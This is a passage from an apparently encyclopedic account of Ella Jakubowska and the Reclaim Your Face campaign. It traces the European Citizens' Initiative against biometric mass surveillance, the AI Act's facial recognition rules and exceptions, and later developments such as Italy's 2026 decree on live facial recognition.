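Jakubowska's argument does not depend on disputing the arrests. She wrote in 2019 that people should not confuse an efficient technology with a necessary one, and the 2020 paper argues that no conceivable benefit justifies the risks. The paper also addresses deletion, saying that even a brief analysis of someone's face counts as processing biometric data. The system still has to scan everyone else to find one wanted person. But prompt deletion reduces one of the dangers she describes, since police cannot reconstruct a person's movements from data they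 no longer have.

Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, proposes graded controls as an alternative to a ban. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), he recommends a proportionality test that would rule out facial recognition for some categories of offence. Police would need independent approval for the deployments that require the most scrutiny, and an independent body would set and enforce standards. He argues that a ban would have prevented more than 900 arrests of wanted people in a single year and deprived regulators of the evidence they need to design safeguards against bias.

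Gikay adds that campaigners once opposed CCTV too, and that many people now consider it indispensable for solving crimes. Jakubowska and Naranjo, by contrast, wrote that even CCTV's supporters have found it hard to prove that cameras prevent crime. Both claims may be right, because cameras can help solve crimes they don't prevent.

Although Gikay favours regulation and Jakubowska a ban, both want clear laws, independent approval and redress, and both doubt that software can read emotions. They disagree about live facial recognition on busy streets. Gikay thinks a good enough reason can justify it. Jakubowska argues that a watchlist does not make the camera targeted, because it scans every passer-by.

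His argument for learning from experience is strong on bias, which researchers can measure while a system is in use. It is weaker on function creep and the chilling effect, because a trial long enough to reveal them would also put in place the cameras and habits she fears.

In 2019, Jakubowska distinguished verification from identification and classification. EDRi returned to the distinction in *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide to telling acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (2022), by the French AI-Regulation Chair, similarly describes facial recognition as a "catch-all" term and supports judging each use separately. In the United States, some legislators have adopted bans or moratoriums and others more detailed regulation, as Tracol explains in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement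 authorities* (2025).

British courts have ruled both ways on live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached privacy, data protection and equality laws, and police forces stopped using the technology live for nearly two years. The Metropolitan Police then won a High Court case in April 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*). The campaign group Big Brother Watch brought the case with Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime worker whom officers had detained after a false match. The claimants relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which the 2020 paper lists among the instruments that already prohibit biometric mass surveillance. The ruling does not bind EU courts, but it counts against the paper's claim that such scanning is unlawful whatever the safeguards.

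## Speaking for Reclaim Your Face

In November 2020, six months after the paper, EDRi and some of its members took their demand for a ban to the public by announcing Reclaim Your Face. The members were Access Now and five national groups: Hermes Center in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece, Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands, Iuridicum Remedium in Czechia and the SHARE Foundation in Serbia. The launch statement listed the groups' earlier victories, such as stopping an unlawful system in the Italian city of Como.

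The Commission was then drafting its law on AI and had not ruled out a ban. Jakubowska told Politico that the campaigners wanted to "put a public voice in front of our EU leaders". Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* includes the interview and records her complaint that politicians had promised a broad European debate on the technology earlier that year.

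Jakubowska was one of several people who spoke for the coalition. Filip Milošević of the SHARE Foundation said at the launch that Serbia's political progress depended on public spaces and organised dissent. Later that month, Lotte Houwing of Bits of Freedom appeared on a two-hour Dutch radio programme and argued for a ban. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club had complained about Clearview AI to Hamburg's data protection authority, which found the company's biometric profile of him illegal but ordered it to delete only that profile.

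The national groups ran their own campaigns, and EDRi's Brussels office coordinated the work on the EU institutions. Andreea Belu, a colleague of Jakubowska's in that office, also represented the coalition in public. How the two women divided the work is not on record.

### The petition

The European Commission (2021) registered the coalition's European Citizens' Initiative on 7 January 2021. The organisers wanted a ban that would apply to companies as well as public authorities and cover trials of the technology.

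The campaign began collecting signatures on 17 February 2021. Jakubowska said at the time that Europeans had "a proud and diverse history of rising up against injustice", citing the fight for universal suffrage and Poland's Solidarity movement. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club warned that biometric surveillance would bring the constant tracking familiar from the internet into the offline world.

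Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* names Diego Naranjo and Riccardo Coluccini, rather than Jakubowska, as the petition's official representatives. It also lists funding of about €46,800 up to August 2021, all but €2,000 of it from EDRi. The EU's forum for such petitions nevertheless calls Jakubowska the "campaign coordinator". She told the forum that the difficulty was turning "a quite heavy policy message" into something people could connect with their daily lives. The campaign was still seeking signatures at the end of 2021, when c-base's *Reclaim Your Face!* (2021) advertised a talk on 28 December about the campaign's progress and plans.

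Signing took more effort than signing an ordinary online petition. National authorities have to verify each signature, so people had to give their full name and nationality and, depending on the country, either their address and date of birth or the number of an identity document. This was awkward for a campaign about protecting personal data. The pandemic also kept volunteers off the streets for much of the first year, and the Commission extended the deadline from February to August 2022 because of it.

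The petition closed on 1 August 2022 with around 80,000 signatures, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Other Stories*. It needed one million. The forum also describes unsuccessful petitions on a wealth tax, garment workers' pay and fossil fuel advertising, each of which gathered more than 200,000 signatures.

*Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (Reclaim Your Face, 2022) partly attributes the result to the campaign's refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media, which the campaign regards as surveillance. It says that only six of about 90 initiatives had ever reached a million signatures, and that all six had used such advertising. This suggests that advertising helps, but not that it would have brought in another 920,000 signatures. Support was also uneven, with almost 30,000 signatures coming from Germany, where three EDRi members led a coalition of more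 than 16 organisations.

The campaign has published other figures that are easy to confuse with the final count:

- More than 70,000 people had signed by 10 May 2022, when 53 organisations sent an open letter, Reclaim Your Face's *Members of the European Parliament* (2022). The petition still had almost three months to run. The count had already passed 61,000 in October 2021, so most signatures came early.
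- "Over half a million supporters" was the campaign's estimate in August 2022 of the people its 76 member organisations represented.
- "Over a million people" appears in an announcement by Reclaim Your Face (2024), which does not explain it. The coalition had by then grown to more than 110 organisations, so the figure probably also counts their supporters. It cannot be a count of signatures.

A petition that falls short places no duty on the Commission, but the forum credits this one with an "outsized influence" on policy. It reports that the campaign contributed directly to the ban in Parliament's version of the AI Act. It also quotes an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who said this was perhaps "the most politically powerful ECI ever". The campaign itself first published that remark.

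The forum also mentions the support of the EU's data protection regulators. The signatures cannot have produced the European Data Protection Supervisor's view, because the petition's text, registered before anyone could sign it, already quoted the Supervisor's call to halt automated recognition in public spaces. The coalition's influence is easier to see in national cases where a member group brought a complaint. For instance, complaints by Hermes Center, Homo Digitalis and others led to the Italian and Greek fines against Clearview AI.

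### The Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The week before, 61 members of Parliament from five political groups had written to it supporting a ban. The proposal dealt with "remote biometric identification", meaning identifying people at a distance by their biometric data, without their active involvement. It would have barred the police from doing this live in public places, with exceptions. Other uses would have counted as high risk and been subject to requirements such as security and human oversight.

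This went further than the Commission's 2020 plan, which contained no ban. EDRi welcomed the principle but criticised the "enormous holes" in the ban. Private companies could still scan shoppers if data protection law allowed it, and police could still search recordings.

On 21 June 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, called for a general ban on the automated recognition of faces, gait and voices, in shops and stadiums as well as streets. Jakubowska told Fortune that their opinion was "clear proof" that facial recognition in such places was "a grave and disproportionate intrusion". *Europe's privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition* (Meyer, 2021) reported that she saw the new law as the chance for a "true ban", because loopholes in the existing rules had let surveillance spread to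 almost every EU country.

She also called the regulators' advice "incontrovertible", which is too strong. The regulators are the EU's leading authorities on privacy, and their support made it harder to dismiss the ban as an activists' demand. But their role in lawmaking is only advisory, and weighing privacy against the needs of the police is partly a political judgement.

### Parliament's ban and the December deal

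Parliament first backed the campaign's position in October 2021, in a non-binding report on police use of AI. The report called for a ban on any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. The coalition had helped defeat attempts, mainly by the centre-right European People's Party, to weaken the report.

The open letter of May 2022 asked members to write the same principle into the AI Act by extending the ban to private companies and recorded images and removing all exceptions. The campaign had also met members working on the law, though its account does not identify who attended. Both of Parliament's lead negotiators announced their support for a ban that month, and one of them, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, promised amendments for a more comprehensive ban.

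On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported that Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance in public. Parliament left police a narrow exception for recorded images, limited to serious crimes and requiring a court's approval. This met most of the campaign's demands. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) called the result "in many ways a win for fundamental rights". Jakubowska later credited Parliament with having "fought hard to limit the damage".

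The governments wanted police to keep live identification for emergencies and the worst crimes. They have a serious argument, because a camera that recognises a newly abducted child at a railway station could help within minutes, whereas a search of recordings might come too late. But the cameras, software and watchlist have to be ready before the abduction, so an exception for rare emergencies may require a permanent capacity to scan everybody.

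Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 36 hours of talks, but it did not include the full ban. Police would be able to use live facial recognition to look for trafficking victims, prevent terrorist attacks and arrest people suspected of certain violent crimes, Common Dreams reported. In its press release *EU AI Act* (2023), EDRi acknowledged that the talks had secured some protections but judged it "too soon to celebrate".

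Jakubowska said it was "hard to be excited" about a law that had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* reports her comment alongside a complaint from the industry group DigitalEurope that the law was yet another burden on companies.

### What the final law allows

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

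- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may begin at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete the data if they do not get it. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and report each use to regulators.

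A government that wants to use the exceptions has to pass a national law, and it may choose stricter rules or none of the exceptions at all. Jakubowska's word "legalise" therefore needs some qualification, because the Act itself gives no police force permission to start scanning. But "taken steps to" is a fair description, because the Act describes what a permissible scheme looks like, and a minister can now present one as compliance with EU law.

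The rules on recorded images are looser. Police may search recordings for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, but they must ask a judge or another authority for approval before the search or within 48 hours of starting it. They need no approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exemption seems to cover a search like the one in the "Mr H" case. But the Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person. It also forbids decisions that harm someone if they are based only on a match.

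Negotiators weakened this part after the political deal. La Quadrature du Net complained in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that "technical" discussions had gutted one of the few safeguards left in the December deal, despite assurances from Spain, the governments' lead negotiator, that nothing of substance would change. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that police no longer needed a serious offence to justify a search and that a vague "threat" of a crime could be enough. With 16 other organisations, it asked the German government to use its freedom under the Act to adopt a complete national ban.

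The coalition did gain a ban in the Act on the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, which is Clearview AI's method. The Act also restricts some software said to read emotions or sort people by sensitive traits, both targets of the 2020 paper.

EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, published under Jakubowska's name in May 2024, called the final Act "disappointingly full of holes" but found "silver linings" for campaigners. She told Computer Weekly that campaigners should keep pushing for the strongest possible application of the rules. Another critic in the Computer Weekly article blamed the governments for weakening the bans, but defended the Act because nothing else would hold the AI industry accountable.

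### Recognition

Politico included Jakubowska in its Tech 28 list in 2021, the year the petition opened and the Commission published its proposal. EDRi describes her as "co-named", so she apparently shared the recognition, though it is unclear with whom. By then journalists regularly asked her for a critical view of EU plans on facial recognition.

On 21 May 2024, the Center for AI and Digital Policy Europe named EDRi its Europe AI Policy Leader in Civil Society for Reclaim Your Face. Jakubowska and Belu accepted the award for the coalition at the opening of CPDP, a data protection conference in Brussels. Belu had also accepted an honorary German award for digital civic engagement on the coalition's behalf in Munich in December 2022, with Matthias Marx and Konstantin Macher but without Jakubowska.

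### Live facial recognition since the Act

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. That November, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to simplify the Act. The proposal did not change the ban on live identification, but it would have delayed the duties on high-risk systems, including the approval rule for searches of recorded images. For biometric identification, the delay would have lasted until December 2027 at the latest. If negotiators kept the delay, police do not yet have to follow the approval rule.

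Negotiators agreed on the final text of the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. EDRi and eight other organisations asked Parliament and the governments to reject it. Their statement, Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), argues that the text weakens the Act and makes it normal to reopen hard-won protections. The statement does not single out the biometric rules or quote Jakubowska.

Italy became the main test of the exceptions in the summer of 2026. The campaign had praised it in 2022 for introducing Europe's first moratorium on facial recognition in public places, but the government was now preparing a decree to let police use the technology there. A Commission spokesperson said the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public and called this "a clear ban", according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect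 EU law, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote.

The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August, after arguments within the governing coalition and with Brussels (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). The basic scheme stayed in place. The changes required both a prosecutor and a judge to examine requests, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and strengthened the role of the data protection authority, according to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026). The rules took effect on 30 September (Zazoom, *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA*, 2026). A day later, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described Italy's move as part of a flurry of activity in Europe that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring.

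Events in Italy support Jakubowska's warning of December 2023, since the government used a decree implementing the AI Act to authorise live facial recognition. But the Act's defenders can point out that the Commission had a specific prohibition to invoke, and that the government added safeguards after the Commission objected. Whether those safeguards work will depend on how often judges refuse to authorise the technology's use.

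Beyond Italy, police in London, Paris, Amsterdam and Berlin are increasingly testing face scanning in public places and at demonstrations, according to TechRadar's August 2026 article *The end of anonymous protest*. London is outside the EU and its AI Act. The testing in Berlin is a bigger setback for the campaign, because the German government that took office in 2021 had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public.

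Some coalition members have had more success with data protection law. In Austria, police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* reports that the authority upheld the group's complaint and ruled that the police had acted unlawfully.
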